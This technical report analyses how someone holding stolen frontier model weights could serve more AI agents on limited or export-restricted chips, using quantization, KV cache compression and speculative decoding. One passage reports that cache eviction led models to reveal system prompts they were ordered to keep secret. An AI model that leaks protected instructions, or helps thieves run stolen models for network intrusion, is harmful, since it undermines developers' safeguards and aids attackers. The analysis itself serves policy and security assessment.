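Any chip can store 4-bit weights, but only a chip with suitable circuits can multiply 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones. Nvidia introduced these circuits with its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, does not support 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't either, according to a list of formats in the same publication.

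Huawei added 4-bit arithmetic with the Ascend 950, which has a prefill version, the 950PR, and a decode version, the 950DT. Huawei executive Eric Xu announced their speeds in a keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). In the table, the 950PR's memory bandwidth comes from Epoch AI and the B200's 4-bit speed comes from *ReSET* (2026). All are peak figures.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth |
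|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | No 4-bit circuits | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 trillion | 9,000 trillion | 8.0 TB/s |

The cards Huawei sells can fall short of the announced figures. The Atlas 350, which uses the 950PR, reaches 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and TrendForce gives its memory bandwidth as 1.4 terabytes per second. Huawei planned to release the 950DT later, in the last quarter of 2026. Its cloud division scheduled a service built on Ascend 950 clusters to open in China on September 30 and in other countries on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

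Going from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can therefore widen the gap between the two sides. When arithmetic limits speed, as in prefill and large decode batches, a B200 does about 15 times as much 8-bit work as an H20. Switching the B200 to 4 bits doubles the ratio to about 30, because the H20 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. The B200 does 4.5 times as much work as an Ascend 950 at either precision. When reading weights limits speed, 4-bit weights help every chip about equally, so the ratio stays about the same.

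Huawei's chips use MXFP4, not Nvidia's NVFP4, so a holder might have to convert a model tuned for Nvidia's format. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) puts the average accuracy gap between the formats at about 10% and reports that two changes to the rounding reduce it to less than 1%. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the choice of rounding method can matter as much as the choice of format, and that MXFP4 gave the best result on two of six small models. The format is therefore a nuisance for a competent team but probably not a serious obstacle.

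### A saving that comes once

Halving the bits per weight halves the memory the weights need, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts it by a factor of four. Few further halvings are practical, because going below 4 bits loses much more accuracy, as the 3-bit results above show, and the chips in the table have no faster arithmetic for it. Some elaborate formats preserve more accuracy at very low precision, but Kurtić and colleagues consider them inefficient for batches of more than one request, which rules them out for serving many users.

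Some developers already get the full memory saving by releasing their models with 4-bit weights. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The Chinese developer Moonshot used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking and released it with 4-bit weights in its experts, which make up nearly all of the model. Anyone who obtains such a model can hardly shrink its weights further. They can still try 4-bit activations, but these help only on chips with circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Estimates of how many chips such a model needs usually include the memory saving already. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, for example, assumes 4-bit weights.

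Developers of closed models rarely disclose the precision at which they serve them. If a thief copies 16-bit weights from a company that serves the model at 4 bits, quantization only lets the thief match what the company already does. The intelligence agency in the earlier example needs a fivefold gain. If its model already has 8-bit weights, quantization can roughly double the number of agents when reading weights is the bottleneck, but it adds almost none on H20s with full batches.

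## Shrinking the attention cache of a trained model

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however many people use it, but each user's session needs its own KV cache, which grows with every token. In long sessions, the caches often limit the number of users more than the weights do. Engineers can shrink a trained model's cache in several ways, some of which need no further training. The savings depend heavily on how compact the cache already was.

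### What the cache stores

In each layer, attention computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, and these are what the cache stores. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The size of the cache is:

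> bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, its cache needs 516,096 bytes per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a single session of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 66.1 GB, which is most of an H100's memory.

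DeepSeek-V3 uses a more compact design called latent attention. For each token, every layer stores a vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. The model can recover the keys and values of all its heads from the 512-number vector. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the cache size as 61 layers × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes, or 70,272 bytes per token.

The table shows how many sessions fit into the memory of sixteen H100s, with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache.

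| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Sessions of 8,192 tokens | Sessions of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB | 206 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 1,057 | 86 |

DeepSeek-V3 has the larger weights, but the same chips can hold about five times as many of its sessions.

Long sessions also slow the chips down, because batching doesn't reduce how much cache they have to read. With 16 Llama sessions of 100,000 tokens, the chips read 826 GB of cache and 405 GB of weights for every step. This takes about 23 milliseconds, so the sixteen chips together write only about 700 tokens per second. If the cache were an eighth of the size, 135 sessions would fit, each step would take about as long, and total output would be about eight times higher. These figures leave out the time for arithmetic and communication between chips, but they show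 why shrinking the cache can be worth more than shrinking the weights for agents with long contexts.

### Quantization and eviction

Quantizing the cache works much like quantizing the weights and needs no training. Storing it in 8 bits seems safe, judging by the reasoning tests that Liu, Sun and colleagues ran.

Going down to 4 bits is less certain to work. DeepSeek did it for a model released in September, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but used quantization-aware training and kept the most recent tokens in the cache at 8 bits because that part was sensitive to rounding. As with weight-only quantization, the chips expand the numbers before computing with them, so the method works on the H20 but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

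The other method that needs no training is eviction, which deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. TOVA deletes the entry for the token that currently receives the least attention. H2O deletes the entry for the token that has received the least attention in total, but protects recent tokens. Because both rely on attention so far, they can delete entries that matter later. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested both with a small Llama model of 1 billion parameters, on school mathematics and on finding a single sentence hidden in a long text.

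| Method | Mathematics, cache halved | Mathematics, cache quartered | Retrieval, cache halved | Retrieval, cache quartered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 47.0 | 47.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| TOVA | 45.0 | 20.2 | 65.2 | 28.0 |
| H2O | 44.0 | 14.7 | 34.0 | 13.4 |

Retrieval declines most because the hidden sentence looks unimportant until the question arrives. The test was harsh because its budget allowed fewer recent tokens than these methods were designed to keep. Larger models also did better. With TOVA and a quarter of the cache, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost no points in mathematics or science, though its programming score fell from 57.0 to 51.1. A 7-billion-parameter model lost between 2 and 7 points on every test.

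Average scores can also hide the failure of individual instructions. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using prompts that contained several instructions. Some instructions stopped working long before others, and the output gave no sign that the model had lost them.

One experiment used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Each prompt began with an order not to reveal the instructions that followed. As the cache shrank, the models kept following the instructions but began to reveal them to anyone who asked. The eviction methods had deleted more of the order than of the text after it. When Chen and colleagues put the order last, the models instead became worse at following the other instructions. Evicting evenly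 from each instruction, or protecting a few hand-picked keywords, reduced the damage. An agent that works unsupervised for hours could do a lot of harm after losing one line of its instructions, so eviction without training is a poor choice for such agents.

### Converting to grouped or latent attention

Early language models gave each attention head its own keys and values. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie and colleagues proposed having several heads share one set, and converted existing models to this design using a small fraction of the original training compute. The converted models were nearly as good as the originals, but the tests covered only encoder-decoder models, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots. Developers now commonly build in this sharing from the start. In Llama 3 70B, 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management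 for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), this reduces the cache of a 128,000-token session from about 336 GB to 42 GB.

Converting a model to latent attention can save more. *Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, MHA2MLA. It first removes the position information from most of the numbers in each key, since these can't be compressed together while they depend on position. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large matrix with smaller ones, to replace the keys and values with one short vector. Finally, it trains the model briefly to recover lost performance. For Llama 2 7B, this took 6 billion tokens, 0.3% of the original training data.

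| Model | Original attention | Loss with 69% of the cache removed | Loss with 88% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | Grouped | 1.2 points | 3.3 points |
| SmolLM 360M | Grouped | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| SmolLM 1.7B | Separate heads | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B | Separate heads | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

The losses are averages over six tests of knowledge and common sense. When Ji and colleagues also quantized the Llama cache, they reduced it by 92%, and the model's score on a set of long-context tasks fell by 0.5%. The 92% figure matches the 69% reduction combined with 4-bit storage.

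The saving looks less impressive next to newer models. Llama 2 7B stores separate keys and values for all 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so its cache takes 524 KB per token, slightly more than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs. The similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped attention and needs only 131 KB. In the table, the two models that already had grouped attention lost the most accuracy, but they were also the smallest, so the results don't show whether grouping or size was responsible.

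*TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) proves that latent attention can reproduce the results of grouped attention with a cache of the same size, so the initial conversion saves no memory. Meng, Yao and Zhang converted two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained them a little further. The converted models then did better in mathematics and programming than grouped versions trained the same way. *CARE* (2026) improves on this kind of conversion by fitting the compression to the data that passes through each layer, again with the cache size held fixed.

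### Training a model to discard tokens

Eviction works much better when the model learns which tokens it can discard. Dynamic Memory Sparsification, developed by Łańcucki and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of Edinburgh, trains the model to predict whether to keep each token, separately for each set of keys and values. A token marked for deletion stays available while the model processes the next 256 tokens, which gives the model time to copy useful information into later entries. Without this delay, scores fell rapidly.

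During the retrofit, the modified model learns to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. The target compression rises gradually, reaching fourfold after 300 training steps and eightfold after 700. For a 32-billion-parameter model, each step takes about 18 seconds on 256 H100s, so 700 steps take three and a half hours. A preparatory stage of 2,000 steps would add about ten hours at the same pace. An organization with a few hundred chips could easily do this.

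At fourfold compression, reasoning models kept most of their accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.0 to 73.3 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a difference of one problem out of 30. Its programming score fell from 57.0 to 54.8. At eightfold compression, the average loss was about 3.5 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 36.5 to 31.3 on graduate-level science questions.

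Łańcucki and colleagues use the number of cache entries read as a proxy for running time. In their 7-billion-parameter model, with 256 requests in a batch, reading the cache takes more than 80% of the time for each step. If an eightfold smaller cache took an eighth of the time to read, each step would be more than three times as fast. A model can also use the saving to make longer attempts at each problem, or more of them. With the same number of cache reads, the 32-billion-parameter model gained an average of 9.1 points on AIME and 9.6 in programming.

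Retrieval is again the weak point. The small Llama model learned to discard tokens by training on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. At fourfold compression, it found the hidden sentence 97% of the time in texts of that length, but only 12% of the time in texts twice as long. When the cache was only halved, it still found the sentence 99% of the time in the longer texts. Training on longer texts would probably help, but it costs more, and agents can need contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

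### Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2

A small cache doesn't guarantee fast decoding. With 100,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3's attention takes about 1.7 trillion operations for each new token, over 20 times as many as the calculations with the model's weights. If such sessions filled the memory of sixteen H20s, the arithmetic would take about twice as long as reading the memory, even at the chips' peak 8-bit speed. Shrinking the cache further without reducing the arithmetic would not let the chips generate more tokens per second.

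DeepSeek dealt with this by adding sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, called an indexer, that quickly scores every earlier token. Full attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At 100,000 tokens of context, this cuts the main attention arithmetic about 49-fold, to roughly 35 billion operations. The indexer still has to score every token, but each score takes little compute. The cache stays the same size because later tokens may need any of its entries.

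DeepSeek added all this to a finished model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where the model's attention would go. It then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to seeing fewer entries. An experimental version performed about as well as the original on short and long tasks, and scored four points higher on an outside test of long-context reasoning. It processed inputs longer than 7,000 tokens two to three times faster, according to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*.

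This is a much larger job than the other retrofits. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the second stage takes roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, excluding attention. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that would take a thousand H100s about six days and a thousand H20s about six weeks. A state could do this, but the chips could not serve users in the meantime. Less training might be enough, since DeepSeek had no particular reason to look for the minimum.

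Engineers have since tried to reduce the indexer's computation by letting layers share one selection of tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. Moderate sharing changed scores by at most a point or two, within the margin of error. The most aggressive version lowered the score on LongBench v2, a test of long-context understanding, by 29.8 points. Extra training reduced this loss to 5.2 points.

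### Replacing attention in some layers

Linear attention shrinks the cache the most because it replaces the separate entries for each token with a fixed-size table that summarizes everything the model has read. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) gives the table's size as 2d² numbers per head, where d is the head dimension. A session of a million tokens therefore takes no more memory than one of a thousand. But a fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long text, so most conversions are hybrids that keep ordinary attention in some layers.

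Jet-Nemotron, a family of small models from 2025, is the best-known example. *Super Apriel* (2026) describes Jet-Nemotron's method as a search that starts from a trained model and leaves the main components of each layer, other than attention, unchanged. The search tries full, linear and sliding-window attention (which covers only the most recent tokens) in different layers to find the best arrangement. The choice of layers particularly affects retrieval. *DASH* (2026) reports a faster search that takes minutes on a single chip. Its hybrid versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were better at finding information in long texts than the released Jet-Nemotron models, and about as good on general tests.

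Kimi Linear, a model that Moonshot designed as a hybrid from the start, indicates how much the cache might shrink. It has 20 layers with linear attention and 7 with latent attention. *KV-LTM* calculates that the model's cache grows by 8,064 bytes per token, compared with 31,104 if all 27 layers used latent attention. That is nearly a fourfold reduction, though the model also needs a fixed amount of memory for each session.

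### Would these methods work on a stolen frontier model?

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Łańcucki and colleagues tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters and no sequences longer than about 32,000 tokens. In these experiments, larger models often lost less accuracy than smaller ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to shrink a frontier model's cache. DeepSeek-V3.2 also shows that a major change to attention can work at 671 billion parameters.

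However, DeepSeek had advantages that a thief would lack. It used the same data mix as the original model's long-context training, then repeated the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. As with quantization, a thief could partly make up for missing data by using the stolen model as a teacher. Łańcucki and colleagues chose to train with a teacher model partly because developers rarely publish their training data. This approach should preserve ordinary behavior fairly well, but nobody has shown that it preserves the ability to work for hours on one task, which is probably what a thief would most want from a frontier model.

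The stolen model may also already have a compact cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists three ways to shrink a cache, whose savings multiply: store less for each entry, store fewer entries, or share entries between layers. Storing entries at lower precision is a fourth way. The retrofits use the same four methods, so they save less on a model whose developer has already applied them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that shrinks the cache by merging the entries of several neighboring tokens into one. Some layers merge moderately and then use only the most relevant entries, while others merge much more heavily and use all of them. Recent tokens also stay available uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of DeepSeek-V3.2's cache, and the V4 models need about 2% of what a common grouped design would. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares entries between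 layers and stores them in 4 bits, which reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token.

A 100,000-token session with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore takes up 89 MB, compared with 51.6 GB for Llama 3.1 405B. Thousands of such sessions would fit on sixteen H100s, so memory would no longer determine how many users they can serve. Eviction would also probably do more harm in such a model. Łańcucki and colleagues note that deleting an entry is more destructive when several heads share it, and in DeepSeek's design all the heads in a layer share each entry. They did not test their method on latent attention.

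Someone with an older model can't easily copy this design, because DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from scratch, on 45 trillion tokens. But someone who steals a model like it gets the compact cache along with the weights. If the intelligence agency's model had a cache like Llama's and its agents used 100,000 tokens each, a 4-bit cache and some learned eviction could be enough for the fivefold gain it needs. If the model had a cache like V4.1-Flash's, the agency's estimate of 20,000 agents would already include nearly all of the saving from a smaller cache.

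## Speculative decoding and its limits on busy servers

Speculative decoding makes a trained model generate text faster without changing its weights or lowering its quality. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. The checking uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise sit idle while the chips read memory. The gain is therefore largest on a server with few requests, and on a very busy server the method can reduce total output.

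### Draft, check and correct

A model has to write its own tokens one at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in parallel, much as it reads a prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe a procedure that repeats four steps:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, and the software records the probability q that the draft model gave to each one.
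2. The large model processes all of these tokens in one pass. This yields its own probabilities for every position, including the one after the last guess.
3. The software goes through the guesses in order. It keeps a guess if the large model's probability p is at least as high as q. Otherwise it keeps the guess with probability p ÷ q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that guess and all later ones. It then draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to the difference p − q. If it rejects nothing, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

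Each round produces at least one token, even if every guess is wrong.

The output follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the text so far is "The car is", and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Draft model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and kept | Added after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
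| blue | 30% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| green | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The draft model proposes "red" too often, so the software keeps only two thirds of those guesses. It replaces the rejected third, which is 20% of all cases, with "blue" and "green" equally, since each is 10 points short. In general, the probability that a word is proposed and kept is the smaller of p and q, and the replacement step adds whatever is needed to reach p. A bad draft model therefore wastes time but doesn't change what the large model writes.

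In practice, the text can still differ slightly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the method in vLLM, a widely used serving engine, and found that answer lengths varied even when the model always chose its most likely token. Lengths also varied without speculation when they changed the batch size. They attribute this to small rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic, which don't consistently lengthen or shorten answers.

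### How many tokens each pass yields

Let a be the acceptance rate, the average probability that a guess survives the check, and let g be the number of guesses per round. If every guess has the same chance, independently of the others, then:

> expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵍ = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

The first token is certain, the second requires one correct guess, the third requires two in a row, and so on. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four guesses, the average yield is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens. Each additional guess adds less than the one before. Ten guesses would yield 4.6 tokens on average, and no draft length could raise the average above 5.

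Drafting also takes time. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of one pass of the large model, then:

> speedup = expected tokens per pass ÷ (1 + g × c)

Leviathan and colleagues used draft models about a hundred times smaller than the large one, and c was always below 0.05. At 0.05, the speedup in the example falls from 3.4 to 2.8. But good small models are not always available. Liu, Yu and colleagues paired a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter draft model, and c was about 0.125. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, they estimate that c is 0.375. With the same acceptance rate and draft length as in the example, these values give speedups of 2.2 and 1.3.

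The formula assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than writing one. This was roughly true in the first experiments, where the model handled one request at a time. Leviathan and colleagues at Google made an 11-billion-parameter model translate and summarize two to three times faster without retraining it. In 2023, Charlie Chen and colleagues published essentially the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

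### Better draft models and what they take to train

Later methods mostly replaced the separate draft model with a small add-on that uses the large model's internal values. EAGLE, the best-known family, adds one or a few layers that predict the next tokens from these values. The first version learned to predict the internal values as well as the tokens. *EAGLE-3* (2025) drops that requirement and trains the add-on to draft several tokens in a row. With about eight times as much training data as the original EAGLE, it was 1.4 times as fast as EAGLE-2 for single requests.

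In multi-token prediction, developers train the add-on together with the model. DeepSeek-V3's module guesses one extra token and is right 85% to 90% of the time, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At that rate, the formula gives about 1.9 tokens per pass, close to the reported speedup of 1.8. Reusing a single module for longer drafts works less well. In tests by Liu, Yu and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air's module had an acceptance rate of 92% for the first guess, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. As a remedy, *GLM-5* (2026) describes training three modules that share the same parameters. With four drafting steps, GLM-5 produced 2.76 tokens per round on its developers' private prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

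Someone who steals a model may find such a module among the stolen files. If not, training one is a modest job. Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) describes three-layer draft models, which Meta trained for 48,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 96 billion tokens. The draft model learns to imitate the large model, which stays unchanged but has to process all of this text. For a large model with 37 billion active parameters, that processing takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, excluding attention. A thousand H20s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about a day and a half. Meta's training data came from the large model's own fine-tuning, but a thief without such data could have the stolen model write similar text.

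The simplest drafting method needs no training. It looks for an earlier passage that ends with the same few tokens as the current text and proposes whatever came next. This works well for editing code, where most of the output repeats the input. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that when the overlap was high, this method was up to 53% faster than EAGLE and EAGLE-3 with three guesses per round, and up to twice as fast with five. On most other tasks it was slower.

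### Why the gain shrinks as batches grow

With four guesses, the large model processes five positions per round but produces only 3.4 tokens on average. Each token therefore takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as in ordinary decoding, even before counting the work of drafting. In a small batch, the extra arithmetic doesn't reduce output, because the chips would otherwise be idle while waiting for memory. When a batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, the extra work displaces other requests and total output falls by about a third.

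The table shows tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit weights on sixteen chips, using the simple decode formula with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four guesses. The calculation leaves out drafting, attention and communication between chips.

| Requests in the batch | H20, ordinary | H20, speculative | H100, ordinary | H100, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 430 | 1,300 | 370 | 1,100 |
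| 256 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 1,300 | 4,300 |
| 670 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 3,300 | 11,200 |
| 5,400 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 27,000 | 18,000 |

At 670 requests, speculation more than triples the H100's output but cuts the H20's by a third. The H20 has much less spare arithmetic speed, which runs out at about 134 requests, or about 45 if the calculation includes attention over 8,000 tokens of context. Speculative decoding therefore helps most on the chips that export controls restrict most. *MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in tests on several kinds of GPU, where chips with more arithmetic speed relative to their memory bandwidth had somewhat larger speedups.

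### Measurements on serving engines

Early papers mostly tested one request at a time, so their speedups are a poor guide to performance on busy servers. The table compares four more recent tests on vLLM and a rival engine, SGLang, that cover larger batches. Three come from the papers by Liu, Yu and colleagues and by Meta, which quotes older results from the developers of EAGLE. The fourth, a coding-agent test, comes from *AgentSpec* (2026).

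| Test | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, EAGLE, school mathematics | 1.73 times as fast at 1 request | 1.21 at 128 |
| Qwen3 8B on SGLang, EAGLE-3 with 21 guesses, school mathematics | 1.85 at 1 | Below 1 at 64 |
| Qwen3 8B on vLLM, EAGLE-3, coding agent | Over 2.5 at 1 | Below 1 above 32 |
| EAGLE on vLLM, older test that Meta quotes | 1.3 at 2 | 0.7 at 48 |

The gain shrinks in every test, but the point at which it disappears varies, partly because the servers check different numbers of guesses. The 21 guesses in the SGLang test form a tree, with several alternatives for each position. Compared with a chain of three guesses, the tree raised the number of tokens per round from 2.25 to 2.92, but the share of guesses accepted fell from 41.5% to 9.5%. The chain stayed faster than ordinary decoding at every batch size that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried. They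 also found that larger models lose their advantage sooner. As the number of requests rose from 1 to 32, EAGLE's speedup on chat prompts fell from 1.68 to 1.61 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.96 to 1.72 for Llama 3 70B.

Good engineering can preserve more of the gain. Meta reports speedups of 1.4 to 2.0 times at large batch sizes in production, after it eliminated delays from chips waiting for ordinary processors and matched the shape of the draft to the batch size. A model that usually runs in small batches might use a tree for a single request and a chain of three guesses for anything larger. The effect of batch size varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B gained more in large batches than in small ones, while Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, gained more in small ones.

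In *Optimizing Speculative Decoding for Serving Large Language Models Using Goodput*, Liu, Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated this choice. They first measured a 7-billion-parameter model on one chip, with the acceptance rate fixed at 0.7. At a low request rate, drafts of three or five tokens were best. At three times that rate, five-token drafts no longer helped. Beyond four times the low rate, even three-token drafts slowed the server.

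Their system, SmartSpec (later renamed TurboSpec), estimates how many tokens each possible draft length would yield and how long the step would take:

> time per step ≈ A × tokens of context + B × tokens to process + C

The first term is the time to read the KV cache, the second is the time for arithmetic, and the third is the time to read the weights. Engineers measure the constants A, B and C beforehand for each combination of model and chip. Before each step, SmartSpec picks the draft length that gives the most accepted tokens per second. Under heavy load it picks zero, which turns speculation off. Compared with ordinary decoding, SmartSpec cut average response times by a factor of 1.2 to 3.2 at low request rates and did not increase them at high rates.

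SmartSpec also illustrates why a server should fill its batches before it speculates. A token from another request is certain to be useful, but with an acceptance rate of 0.7, a request's first guessed token is useful 70% of the time and its second only 49%. Each guess takes as much of the large model's arithmetic as a token that is certain to be useful.

### Long contexts

Unlike batching, speculative decoding reduces cache reads, because the large model reads a request's cache once to check all the tokens guessed for that request. This helps with long contexts, where reading caches can leave computing capacity unused even in large batches. In *MagicDec*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this to speed up Llama 3.1 8B by up to 2.51 times in batches of 32 to 256 requests.

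In the earlier example, sixteen H100s generated about 700 tokens per second while serving 16 Llama 3.1 405B sessions of 100,000 tokens each. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four guesses, the same memory reads would yield about 2,300 tokens per second, not counting the time spent drafting.

However, this exception depends on a large cache. DeepSeek-V3's cache is compact, so when sessions of 100,000 tokens fill the memory of sixteen H20s, arithmetic is already the bottleneck, and speculative decoding would add more of it. Sparse attention, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, would remove some of that arithmetic.

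### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each guess can call on different experts, so checking several tokens may require more weight reads than writing one. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) points out that this makes long drafts risky, since the last few guesses are the likeliest to fail but still add experts to the pass. Huang and colleagues estimate the number of experts that t tokens use in a layer with E experts, of which each token uses K:

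> experts used ≈ E × (1 − (1 − K ÷ E)ᵗ)

For DeepSeek-V3, one token uses 8 of 256 experts and five tokens use about 38. In a batch of 64 requests, however, ordinary decoding already uses about 222, so speculation can add only about 34. Huang and colleagues therefore predicted that the speedup from speculation would rise with batch size, as ordinary decoding came to use nearly all the experts, and then fall as computing capacity ran short. Their tests on Qwen2 57B, which has 64 experts per layer, followed this pattern. The highest speedup was 2.29, on programming tasks when the model always chose its most likely token. In conversation with random sampling, the best speedups were only 1.05 to 1.29. Huang and colleagues recommend the method for organizations that run a private chatbot with tens of requests at a time.

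Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, found a different pattern in newer models. They tested ten models of 30 billion to a trillion parameters, using vLLM with three guesses per round. Models with a few large experts behaved as Huang and colleagues had predicted, but many with numerous small experts sped up most when the server was handling one request, or only slightly more, at a time.

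By the formula, a pass that checks four tokens of DeepSeek-V3 reads about 2.6 times as many bytes of weights as a pass that writes one. Ranjan and colleagues found that it took only 1.27 times as long on eight B200s, partly because neighboring tokens often use the same experts. In Kimi K2.5, four consecutive tokens used about 23 experts per layer instead of the 31 expected from random choice. The chips also spend much of each step on work other than reading experts. In a small Qwen model, the experts made up 67% of the weights but took only 33% of the running time on an H100.

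These results revise Huang and colleagues' prediction, but its logic largely holds because large batches still eventually use up the chips' arithmetic capacity. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes that published measurements conflict on whether speculative decoding helps such models at all, so an operator would have to test it on the specific model and chips.

### Fast answers or maximum output

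Someone with a stolen model who wants fast answers for a few users can reasonably expect speculative decoding to make the model run about twice as fast, with no loss in answer quality. The extra speed could matter a great deal for an agent searching for a way into a computer network. Speculative decoding would require a little memory and perhaps a few days of engineering and training. Reaching the same speed by adding chips would cost much more.

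An H20 holder who wants as many tokens as possible gains much less from speculation. The best policy is to fill the batches first and turn speculation off once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even DeepSeek-V3's built-in module slightly reduces throughput. The intelligence agency that wants to run 100,000 agents would gain little from speculation if its batches are already full. If it has too little memory for more agents, speculation can't make room for them, because the draft model needs memory too. Speculation could make the existing 20,000 agents work faster if they have long contexts and large caches, but probably not five times faster.

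Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Epoch AI's for Kimi K2.6 already include speculative decoding, so applying the speedup to them would count it twice.

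## Mixture-of-experts models and large-scale serving

A mixture-of-experts model needs much less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but the chips still have to hold all of its weights. To run cheaply, it needs a group of chips and many requests to process at once. For DeepSeek-V3, an efficient group ranges from two servers to a few hundred chips, depending on the type of chip. Needing a group that large is an obstacle for someone with a handful of chips, but not for a state.

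### How routing works

In each expert layer, a small component called the router scores all 256 experts for every token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their results and that of the shared expert, which every token uses:

> layer output = g₁ × (output of first chosen expert) + … + g₈ × (output of eighth chosen expert) + (output of shared expert)

The router derives the weights g₁ to g₈ from its scores, and it makes a new choice for every token in every layer.

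Each token uses 37 billion of the model's roughly 671 billion parameters, including one in 32 of the routed experts. The routed experts must therefore have about 654 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 17 billion. A dense model of the same size would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token.

The drawback is that routing spreads a batch thinly over the experts. With 64 requests, each of DeepSeek-V3's experts gets only two tokens on average. It takes 2,048 requests to give each expert as many tokens as a dense model's weights get from 64.

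### Why a small fleet is inefficient

Memory limits how many requests a small fleet can take on. The weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits, however many chips share them, and only the remaining memory can hold users' KV caches:

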